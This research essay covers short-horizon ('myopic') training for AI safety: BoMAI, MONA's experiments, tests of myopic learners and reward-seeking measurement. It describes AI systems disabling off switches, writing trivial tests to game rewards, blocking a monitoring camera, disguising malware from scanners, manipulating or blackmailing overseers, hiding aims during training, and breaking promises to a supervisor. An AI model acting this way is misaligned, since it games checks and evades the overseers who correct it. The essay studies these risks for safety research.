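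If each call had its own reward, based only on the work done in that call, disabling the command would earn nothing. An assessor therefore needs to know which actions share a reward, and can't work that out from the length of a call or a conversation.

### Finding the true episode

Mallen defines an episode as "a set of actions that share reward with the current action". An episode may be shorter or longer than a transcript, which is the record of a single conversation or run. If developers train a model to check its own work and score the check separately, the work and the check belong to different episodes, even within one transcript. If many transcripts contribute to one result that receives one reward, they belong to the same episode.

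Consider a coding agent that writes a patch over 30 calls and then reviews it. Its developers might use these rewards:

| Reward | Actions that share it |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of the finished patch | The 30 calls that wrote the patch |
| A person's rating of the review | The calls that wrote the review |
| A score for the whole project on Friday | Every call that week by all five agents on the project |

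With only the first two rewards, the transcript contains two episodes. Adding the third creates an episode that lasts a week and includes other agents' work. An assessor who treated each transcript as one episode would misidentify the episodes in both cases.

The assessor should therefore start from the rewards, listing every score that changed the weights and tracing which outputs each score made more or less likely. The list should also record when each score became final, because a rating that arrives three days after the output extends the horizon by three days. If developers train on user ratings from the deployed product, those ratings belong on the list too.

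Some training methods connect actions in less obvious ways. For instance, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt relative to the others. Mallen points out that if one attempt found a way to sabotage the others, training would favour that attempt. Many methods also limit how much a single update can change the probability of an action, which can give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

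Developers can also select for behaviour without a numerical reward. If they train several versions of a model and deploy the one that looks best, they favour whatever made it look best across all the behaviour they examined. Mallen warns that repeated selection like this could produce a system that values being deployed and will give up reward on the current task for it. A list of rewards would not show that the system's horizon extends beyond the current task.

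Even a complete list can't show what the trained system values. When the only reward comes at the end, a system that chooses each action for that action's own return behaves just like one that seeks the reward for the whole episode. The two could behave differently in use, where there may be no reward at all and the system has to generalise from training. A system that treats each request as an episode has little time to gain power before the episode ends. Mallen argues that taking power becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward if the system treats its whole deployment as one episode. Developers can shorten the episodes in training, but they still have to test how much of its deployment the trained system treats as one episode.

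## Training for a short horizon

Developers can train a system to have a short horizon in two ways. They can seal off each episode, so that nothing the system does reaches the outside world until all the episode's rewards are final. Or they can shrink the episode to a single action and have an overseer judge how useful that action will be later. The best-developed design for sealed episodes comes with proofs, but nobody can run it. Developers can run the best-known single-action design, though its safety depends on the overseer.

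### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode, and the door opens only after the episode has ended. The next episode starts when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

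BoMAI is neither stateless nor without a goal. It makes its predictions from a complete record of all past episodes, and it plans to get as much reward as it can. Only its horizon is short. At step j of an episode whose last step is m, it maximises the expected value of

rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ,

and rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

The safety argument follows from the timing. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can do nothing there until the door opens. By then the episode's rewards are final, so no outside event can increase the total that BoMAI is maximising. This would be true even if BoMAI knew everything, including how to take over the world. Cohen and colleagues contrast BoMAI with AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, which lacks this limit. They expect AIXI would eventually seek power to control its own reward.

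A short horizon does not remove drives that increase reward within the episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each. If the door opened after the sixth step, BoMAI would lose the remaining 3.2 in reward, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room, perhaps by promising that the best part of its answer is still to come. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might seek power inside the box, and claim only that it would not seek power outside it.

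### What Cohen and colleagues prove

The argument from timing assumes that the agent understands its situation, but BoMAI has to learn about it. It starts with a huge collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world produces replies and rewards, and plans each episode with whichever is currently the most probable. Sometimes it hands a whole episode over to a human mentor, who is not the operator. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from it.

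The first of four theorems about the agent's ability shows that, if pᵢ is the probability that the mentor takes over episode i, the expected value of p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + … is finite, so the agent asks for help less and less. The sum is finite because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, which the mentor's episodes reduce. The next two theorems show that the agent's predictions approach the truth, both for the mentor's actions and for its own. The fourth shows that the agent's expected reward per episode therefore eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks towards zero. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives fuller versions of these proofs.

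Accurate predictions aren't enough for safety, because the agent could still be wrong about where its reward comes from. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has tampered with that cell, both models fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the cell.

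Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. A world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode, and its initial weight is proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing ten more cells cuts a model's weight to about a thousandth. A model in which the outside world stands still while the door is shut needs memory only for the room, but one in which the agent's actions change the outside world, which then changes the reward, needs memory for both.

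The fifth theorem is the safety result. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a harmless model. In a harmless model, an episode's rewards do not depend on anything that the episode's actions cause outside the room.

The results need two assumptions:

1. The true world is among the hypotheses. To make sure of this, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every world that a computer could simulate. BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives, which is why nobody can run it.
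2. Every harmful model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory during an episode than the true one does. This is plausible but unproven. In support, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. That is weak evidence about models of the whole world.

The theorem also doesn't specify the episode in which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, but their argument for this is only informal.

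BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no incentive to protect it. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, which means its answers may be persuasive and wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this safe enough to fix by trial and error, which seems optimistic if the answer is, say, a drug design and the operator has the drug made. They are more concerned that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless it gets a high reward. But they argue that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent this by leaving the room and doing nothing.

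None of this protects an assistant with internet access, because its actions affect the world during the episode. To apply the same argument to a real system, a developer has to show that every reward is final before the output can affect the outside world.

### Approval as a source of foresight

Most useful agents have to send messages, run code and see what happens, so they can't work in a sealed room. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which don't need one. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It would disable its off switch only if it expected the overseer to approve.

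An approval-directed agent can do better than one that imitates Hugh, because it can take actions that Hugh would never have thought of but would recognise as good. However, a thorough search for the highest rating may turn up actions that exploit mistakes in Hugh's judgement, or in the agent's estimate of it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired plan that requires at least two steps. Such plans can be hard to spot, since each step may look harmless and an early step can undermine the checks on a later one. The usual remedy is to correct the reward once someone notices the bad behaviour, so it fails when the behaviour goes undetected.

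As in the Bellman equation, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises the immediate reward, r(s, a), plus γ times the expected value of the situation that follows. MONA replaces the second term and favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate, made when the action is taken, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To apply this to a language model, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and train as usual. Many chatbots are already trained in a fairly similar way, because people rate single replies and each rating reinforces only that reply.

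Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with ordinary training using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts. In ordinary training, paths lead from the current action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. With MONA, the only paths lead through the action's immediate result to the immediate reward and the approval. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control any later situation or reward.

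Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also depends on the diagram being right. If the overseer waits to see what happens before rating the action, the action can again affect the approval through later events.

### Why one-step training can still reward long-range plans

A system trained to optimise only one step ahead can still act far-sightedly, because the reward for that step can include long-run value. In the off-switch problem with γ = 0.9, the true long-run value was 9 for disabling the switch and 5.05 for working. If trainers reward each action with that value, a machine that maximises only its next reward will disable the switch, just as a far-sighted one would. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that one-step optimisation produces a policy that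 is optimal in the long run if the approval added to each action's immediate reward equals the value an optimal policy could get afterwards. The proof is short, because the Bellman equation requires an optimal policy to pick the action with the largest total of immediate reward and later value in every situation.

Now suppose an overseer who doesn't want the machine to touch its switch gives disabling it a score of 0 and working a score of 1. These scores match the machine's original rewards, so a one-step optimiser chooses to work, but a machine that added them up over time with γ = 0.9 would still disable the switch. Safety in this example requires both the short horizon and the overseer's disapproval.

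Approval can go wrong even if the overseer doesn't plan perfectly. Suppose the approval is an accurate forecast of what the machine would earn if it always worked from then on and never touched the switch. Working now scores about 1.82, the value of always working with a live switch. Disabling the switch still scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, because a machine with a dead switch earns 10 by always working. The one-step optimiser therefore disables the switch, although the policy assumed in the forecast never does.

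This is an instance of another theorem that Farquhar and colleagues prove. If the approval comes from the value of some expert's policy, a one-step optimiser earns at least as much as the expert. The theorem explains how MONA could produce systems that outperform the people they learn from, but here the improvement is disabling the switch. To prevent this, the overseer has to lower its approval of the act itself, no matter how much reward would follow.

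### The test-writing experiment

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompts told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

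The team trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores. The only difference was whether the program's score also reinforced the tests written in the first step.

Marks for correctness had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial one both get full marks for correctness, and the program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones.

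| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary training reinforces in the first step | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| What MONA reinforces in the first step | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards writing trivial tests. MONA doesn't favour either trivial or reasonable tests, so a model that starts out writing reasonable ones isn't trained to stop.

The results fit this explanation. The models with ordinary training scored higher on their own tests but worse on separate, high-quality tests that they never saw. For a list-sorting problem, one such model, after about 500 training steps, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Models trained with MONA also tried multi-step hacks during training, but training did not reinforce them.

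In the second step, a model trained with MONA could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This hack takes only one step, so someone has to catch it by checking that step.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in a loan application task, where ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to itself but MONA did not.

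### The camera experiment and the choice of horizon

The third task let the team vary the horizon. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get nearly twice the reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view, then pushing both boxes into the hole.

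Farquhar and colleagues first calculated a policy that does the task as intended, then used the value of each situation under that policy as the approval. They could add random noise to simulate a worse overseer. They then computed the agent's behaviour for horizons from one step to the full 50.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. Noisy approval made short-sighted agents worse at the task, so they needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to manage the task at all.

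The safe horizon was also longer when cheating was harder. In a version with see-through boxes, the agent had to line up one, two or three of them to block the camera, and it could be given a longer horizon before it started cheating when it needed more boxes. As with the drives in the off-switch example, the limit depends on how soon the bad plan brings reward, and in a real task nobody knows how long the shortest bad plan takes.

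A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the second step makes the wrong path look attractive. A short-sighted agent can also carry out a long hack without planning it, if each part happens to bring reward soon enough. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but it means they can't prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks beyond a certain length.

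The camera result also holds for agents that learn by trial and error with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's published data that after ordinary training, agents cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, none cheated and 99.9% did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, it stopped cheating, so MONA doesn't work merely by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

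### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues found that a one-step horizon lost its benefit in the loan task when approval was based on what actually happened, which a developer might think more objective than an overseer's opinion. After the first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the final score became the approval for that step. The trained model soon learned to word its first step so that the frozen copy completed the hack without any coordination between them.

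Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
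| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecast may count a hack as a success |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result decides | The agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

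They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. For an assessor, the list means that a developer who says "we train on single steps" also has to say where the score for each step comes from and whether it was calculated from later events.

Heath began to test how well approval works when it comes from a trained model, as it probably would in practice. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

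This result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to cheat. The result does show that MONA's success depends substantially on accurate approval, which the original camera experiment got from a calculation.

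### Ngo's case against myopic training

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of this approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Farquhar and colleagues highlight his concern that a model may learn to optimise within its own computation, whatever the training method optimises. They link this to the possibility that a model has a stable "character", which could lead it to pursue reward hacks that training never directly encouraged.

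The off-switch calculation makes this concern more pressing. To be useful in long tasks, a system needs approval that reflects long-term consequences. A good way to predict such approval is to think about those consequences, so one-step training may produce a system that plans far ahead. If it does, the overseer has to judge long-term consequences, which is difficult, and the system may understand them better than the overseer does.

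Farquhar and colleagues concede that although MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, it doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt them. They argue in its defence that MONA only rewards foresight that makes sense to the overseer. An agent may be able to think of a plan that no human could understand, but carrying it out would earn no extra approval and would probably reduce its reward.

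The MONA paper gives the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, while its developers scan all outgoing code. If ordinary training penalises the agent whenever the scanner finds malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code brings no reward unless the overseer sees a good reason for it, even if the overseer has never thought about scanners.

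This is a good answer to what training rewards, but it doesn't settle what the trained system values, which is the part of Ngo's concern that matters most to an assessor. Training on single actions may produce a system that cares only about single actions, but the incentive theorem can't show that it does.

### The cost in capability

MONA discourages some good plans along with the bad ones. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In Go this would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. Where the reward is flawed, some of the lost reward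 would have come from hacks. In the test-writing experiment, for example, the MONA models had lower measured scores but wrote better programs.

Developers can recover some capability by counting the actual rewards of the next few steps and using approval only for what comes after. They can also make each step larger, for example by treating a hundred clicks as one action. Both changes give the system more room to find a hack on its own. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. They warn that this could severely restrict a system far more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how severely.

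In early 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they thought too weak to need it, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

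## Testing whether short-horizon training produced a short-horizon system

Short-horizon training doesn't guarantee a system that values only the short term, so an assessor also has to test the finished system. An obvious test is to offer it a choice between some reward now and more reward after its supposed horizon. If it chooses the later reward, its horizon may be longer than its developers intended. Researchers first tried this on learning algorithms, and some supposedly myopic learners failed in unexpected ways.

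### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a version in which a learner plays each round against its own previous action, which it cannot see. These are the rewards:

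| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time and get −0.5 a round, even though it would get 0 by always cooperating. Cooperating is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. A learner with γ = 0.3 would also defect, so always defecting puts an upper limit on the learner's horizon but doesn't show that it values only the current reward.

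In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The best prediction for both in any single round is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. A myopic learner has no reason to do this, because predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected penalty and only the next round's penalty is reduced, by the other number's variance.

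Standard learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. In the dilemma, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with γ = 0 learned to defect.

### How selection can undo a short horizon

When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate in the dilemma, even though each learner still had γ = 0. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

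One cause is that selection can favour learners for their results over several rounds. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training failed even when it selected after every round, because learners that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, and their current scores include the benefit of that earlier cooperation. In a group of five learners that always cooperate, for example, each scores 0. If one starts defecting, it scores 0.5 in that round, so the algorithm copies it over another learner. In the next round it scores −0.5, because it has now defected twice in a row, and the remaining cooperators score higher.

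The same correlation skewed Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. With γ = 0 and no selection among learners, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. If each choice were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can keep the two estimates so close that the learner never settles on defecting. In some runs, the learner was still cooperating after 50,000 rounds.

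These failures occurred only from a particular starting point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's previous action to "cooperate" and gave it an artificial memory of defecting and receiving a reward of −0.5. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The learners that failed gave no weight to later rewards and had misestimated the current one, so a failed test doesn't prove that a system gives weight to future rewards.

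### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperators then look worse than their competitors, so selection stops favouring them.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests, and Q-learning passed in all 30 runs. But learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and selection took place after every round.

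It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in the topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by learning what users wanted or by changing the users. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more, and changed the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy.

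Swapping did little to reduce these changes and slowed learning when there was no selection. The copies of the site began with the same users but diverged, so good recommendations on one copy could be poor on another. Swapping requires environments that stay similar, which is hard to arrange when the environment consists of people.

The experiments support the earlier warning about repeated selection among versions of a model. A team that repeatedly picks the best version and continues training from it is doing much the same thing as population-based training, even if every reward concerns a single step.

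### Applying the test to language models

The dilemma tests a learning algorithm that starts from scratch, whereas an assessor usually has a finished model. A November 2023 proposal would apply the dilemma to language models to check that pretraining had left them consequence-blind. The main difficulty is giving the model the goal of maximising its current reward. A prompt can state the goal, but the result may depend on the wording. A model may also cooperate because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text.

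The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dilemma with γ = 0. The proposal treats failure after this training as much stronger evidence of a hidden long-term aim. But the model's training data probably includes descriptions of the test, and a capable model with such an aim might recognise the test and defect to pass it. Using an invented language might make imitation less likely.

Murphy had earlier helped test whether fine-tuned language models steer their own text. The researchers expected these models to look beyond the next token, because fine-tuning rewards completions of many tokens. A model can steer its text this way within one answer, so such steering doesn't show whether the model values later episodes.

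### Why a short-horizon system might give up reward

Even a system that values only its current episode might give up reward in such a test because of how it reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) illustrates this with a button that gives 1 in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A system that maximises only its current reward should press it. In the example, refraining stands for deception, because a deceptive system gives up reward now to get more later. The button is a stricter test than the dilemma, since a system will refrain if it weights the next episode even slightly more than a tenth as much as the current one.

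A commenter objected that it is strange for an action to change the reward in another episode. Another replied that this is the point of the example. If episodes never affect each other, a system that values later episodes may behave just like one that doesn't.

Suppose the system knows that a copy of itself faced the same button in the previous episode, and expects that the copy made the same choice it will make. If it presses, it gets 1 but expects to lose 10 because of the copy's press, for a total of −9. If it refrains, it expects 0. Refraining therefore looks better, even though its choice can't change what the copy did.

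Refraining can look better even if the two choices don't always match. If they match with probability q, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth −10(1 − q), so refraining looks better when q is above 0.55. With real systems, the benefit might be being deployed or avoiding a large change to the weights.

A system can also refrain from pressing because it doesn't know which step it is in. Suppose pressing gives the system 1 but takes 10 from every system after step 1,000. If the probability that the system is past that step is p, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10p, so the system should refrain if p is above 10%. Similarly, a system that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively in case the benefit comes now.

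*Open Problems with Myopia* gives another example in which Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is an even chance that the game swaps their actions before working out the rewards, defecting against a cooperator averages only 0.5, while cooperating still earns 1. Cooperating is better whenever the chance of a swap is above one in three, even though neither player has become less selfish or more interested in the future.

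In one example, a system can press one button to gain 1 reward and end the environment, or another to lose 1 reward and give 10 to the system in the previous episode. It might press the second button because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist.

The button test also assumes that the system wants reward. A system could have a short horizon and the goal "do not press the button". Any sequence of actions fits some short-horizon goal, so behaviour can't establish a horizon unless we assume something about the goal. The most worrying case is a short-sighted goal of doing well in training. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers this unlikely in practice because such a goal is more complicated than most training objectives.

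### Proposed remedies and their problems

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building systems with a "dumb decision theory". Such a system would defect against its copies, break agreements with systems in other episodes and never be uncertain about where it is. It would also refuse to pay a predecessor that might be simulating it, and never become or build a system that reasons differently.

Causal decision theory, which compares actions only by what they cause, meets several of these requirements. A system that follows it presses the button because pressing can't affect what its predecessor did. But such systems do worse on many problems of this kind, so they have reason to change how they make decisions, which fails to meet the last requirement.

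*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a stricter rule, intended to prevent deception while keeping a system otherwise competent. An LCDT agent assumes that its action cannot influence any other decision, including people's decisions and its own later ones. In a causal diagram, it removes the final arrow on each path from its action to another decision. The agent then sees no point in deceiving an overseer, because it assumes that the overseer will make the same decision either way.

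This rule can also prevent useful planning. The corridor robot described earlier fetches the key because it will later use the key to open the door. An LCDT robot assumes that its later moves won't depend on whether it has the key, so it has no reason to fetch it. It could still succeed if a single action could specify the whole route. Another objection is that some part of the system has to learn the causal diagram and mark which events are decisions, and nobody has shown that this part would be short-sighted.

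Commenters on *Open Problems with Myopia* disagreed about whether keeping a system "dumb" in these ways is realistic. One thought it might be about as hard as aligning the system. The same commenter pointed out that a system can be completely sure where it is and still believe it is in a simulation. BoMAI, the boxed agent described earlier, plans with only its most probable world-model, but this won't help if that model describes a simulation.

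A more hopeful commenter argued that ordinary reinforcement learning already favours defecting against copies if training includes suitable problems. Selection among whole policies could instead favour cooperating with copies, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The commenter still worried about systems that are unsure where they are, because acting on that doubt may not reduce their reward in training.

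MONA, too, leaves in place the incentive to influence an overseer who approves each action. As a different remedy, developers could withhold from the overseer whatever might sway them, such as the propaganda in a novel that the system plans to write. But an overseer who hasn't seen the propaganda is worse at judging the novel's effects.

### How far a reward-seeker's concern reaches

Recent work focuses on systems that pursue reward itself, or something close to it such as a good mark. Their horizon depends on which rewards matter to them:

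- A single-action seeker wants the reward that will reinforce its current action.
- An on-episode seeker wants reward for the whole current episode.
- A beyond-episode seeker also wants reward for other episodes, for example for every copy with the same weights.

Single-action and on-episode seekers behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. Redwood Research argues that developers can exploit this by using MONA to favour single-action seekers, then telling the system that its actions in deployment will be judged only by the final result. Such a system would be as useful as an on-episode seeker but possibly safer, because it is nearly impossible to take over the world in one action.

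A system that seeks reward only for its current action could still coordinate across several actions, but it would have to rely on later actions to reward earlier ones. Suppose one action helps the system seize control of the reward at a later action. The system would then gain nothing by rewarding the earlier action. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for a lift but has no selfish reason to pay after reaching town. At each action, the system would also have a reason to leave the risk of getting caught to other actions. Redwood Research takes little comfort from these obstacles, because a system that controlled the reward could reward the earlier actions while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to do so might be enough.

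The difference between on-episode and beyond-episode seekers matters more for safety, because a beyond-episode seeker can wait, help other copies and hide its aims to make sure it is deployed, while an on-episode seeker must get what it wants before the episode ends.

A system can care about reward beyond its own episode and still have a short horizon in calendar time. For example, it might want reward for a thousand copies of itself today but not care about next year. Such a system would have little reason to resist a change to its goals that took effect later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that many reward-seekers will have short calendar horizons, because training only rewarded fairly immediate results.

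### Which reach training favours

A model may come to pursue reward beyond the current episode. Training text often refers to all copies of a model by a single name, and developers may train a stable character before most of the reinforcement learning. When the model begins to pursue reward, it may therefore pursue it for everything that shares its name or weights. One experiment provides weak evidence of this. Researchers deliberately trained a model to reward-hack, then asked it to write instructions for detecting reward hacking. The model weakened the instructions, although nobody would use the detector in that episode.

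Whether training removes a model's concern for outcomes beyond the current episode depends on whether episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and a separate episode then rewards it for reporting this honestly. A model with that concern might hide the cheating to stop the developers from fixing the loophole, but it would lose the reward for the report. Coding agents that share a project face the same conflict if each is rewarded only for its own part. If episodes never interact, the wider concern doesn't reduce the model's reward, so training puts little pressure on the model to lose it.

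A system that seeks reward beyond the current episode could also protect its goal by acting in training as if it cared only about that episode. Reward-seekers may find this relatively easy because they already track how developers judge them, and those that do it are more likely to pass the developers' inspections. But such a system constantly has a reason to pursue extra reward for other copies, and it loses reward on its own episode if it does. Training may also need only a small change to the weights to narrow the goal from "our reward" to "my reward".

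Researchers who weighed these considerations in 2026 gave these tentative credences for reward-seekers in the near future:

| Type of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, hides its wider concern during training | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, does not hide it | 20% |

They favour the on-episode type mainly because they doubt near-future models will be good at protecting their goals and expect some interaction between training episodes. They also think what a model counts as itself is easy to change. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes expresses concern about the end of a conversation, which suggests that it partly identifies with that conversation and not with all its copies.

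These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply only if a system is a reward-seeker of one of these types. But a 45% chance that such a system cares about outcomes beyond the episode is high enough that an assessor shouldn't use the length of a system's training episodes to infer how far ahead its goals extend.

### Measuring reward-seeking

It is easier to measure whether a model seeks reward than how far ahead its concern extends. When a grader (the automatic process that scores a model's output) rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes behaves the same as one that cares about satisfying the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

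The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other the reverse. If each copy then uses the quotation marks its grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking to that extent. The team used documents because a model that reads a preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

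They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader over users, the leadership or an invented European law grew as training went on. This growth was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two. When the documents put two of the other parties in conflict, the differences changed comparatively little.

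Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents said the grader rewarded:

| Version of the model | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

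Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and raised the late version's odds almost 70-fold. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method also usually worked on models they themselves had trained to please a particular party, although a model trained to please users still sided with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

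The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. A model that shows no gap might not be seeking reward, or it might not have recalled the documents during the task. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

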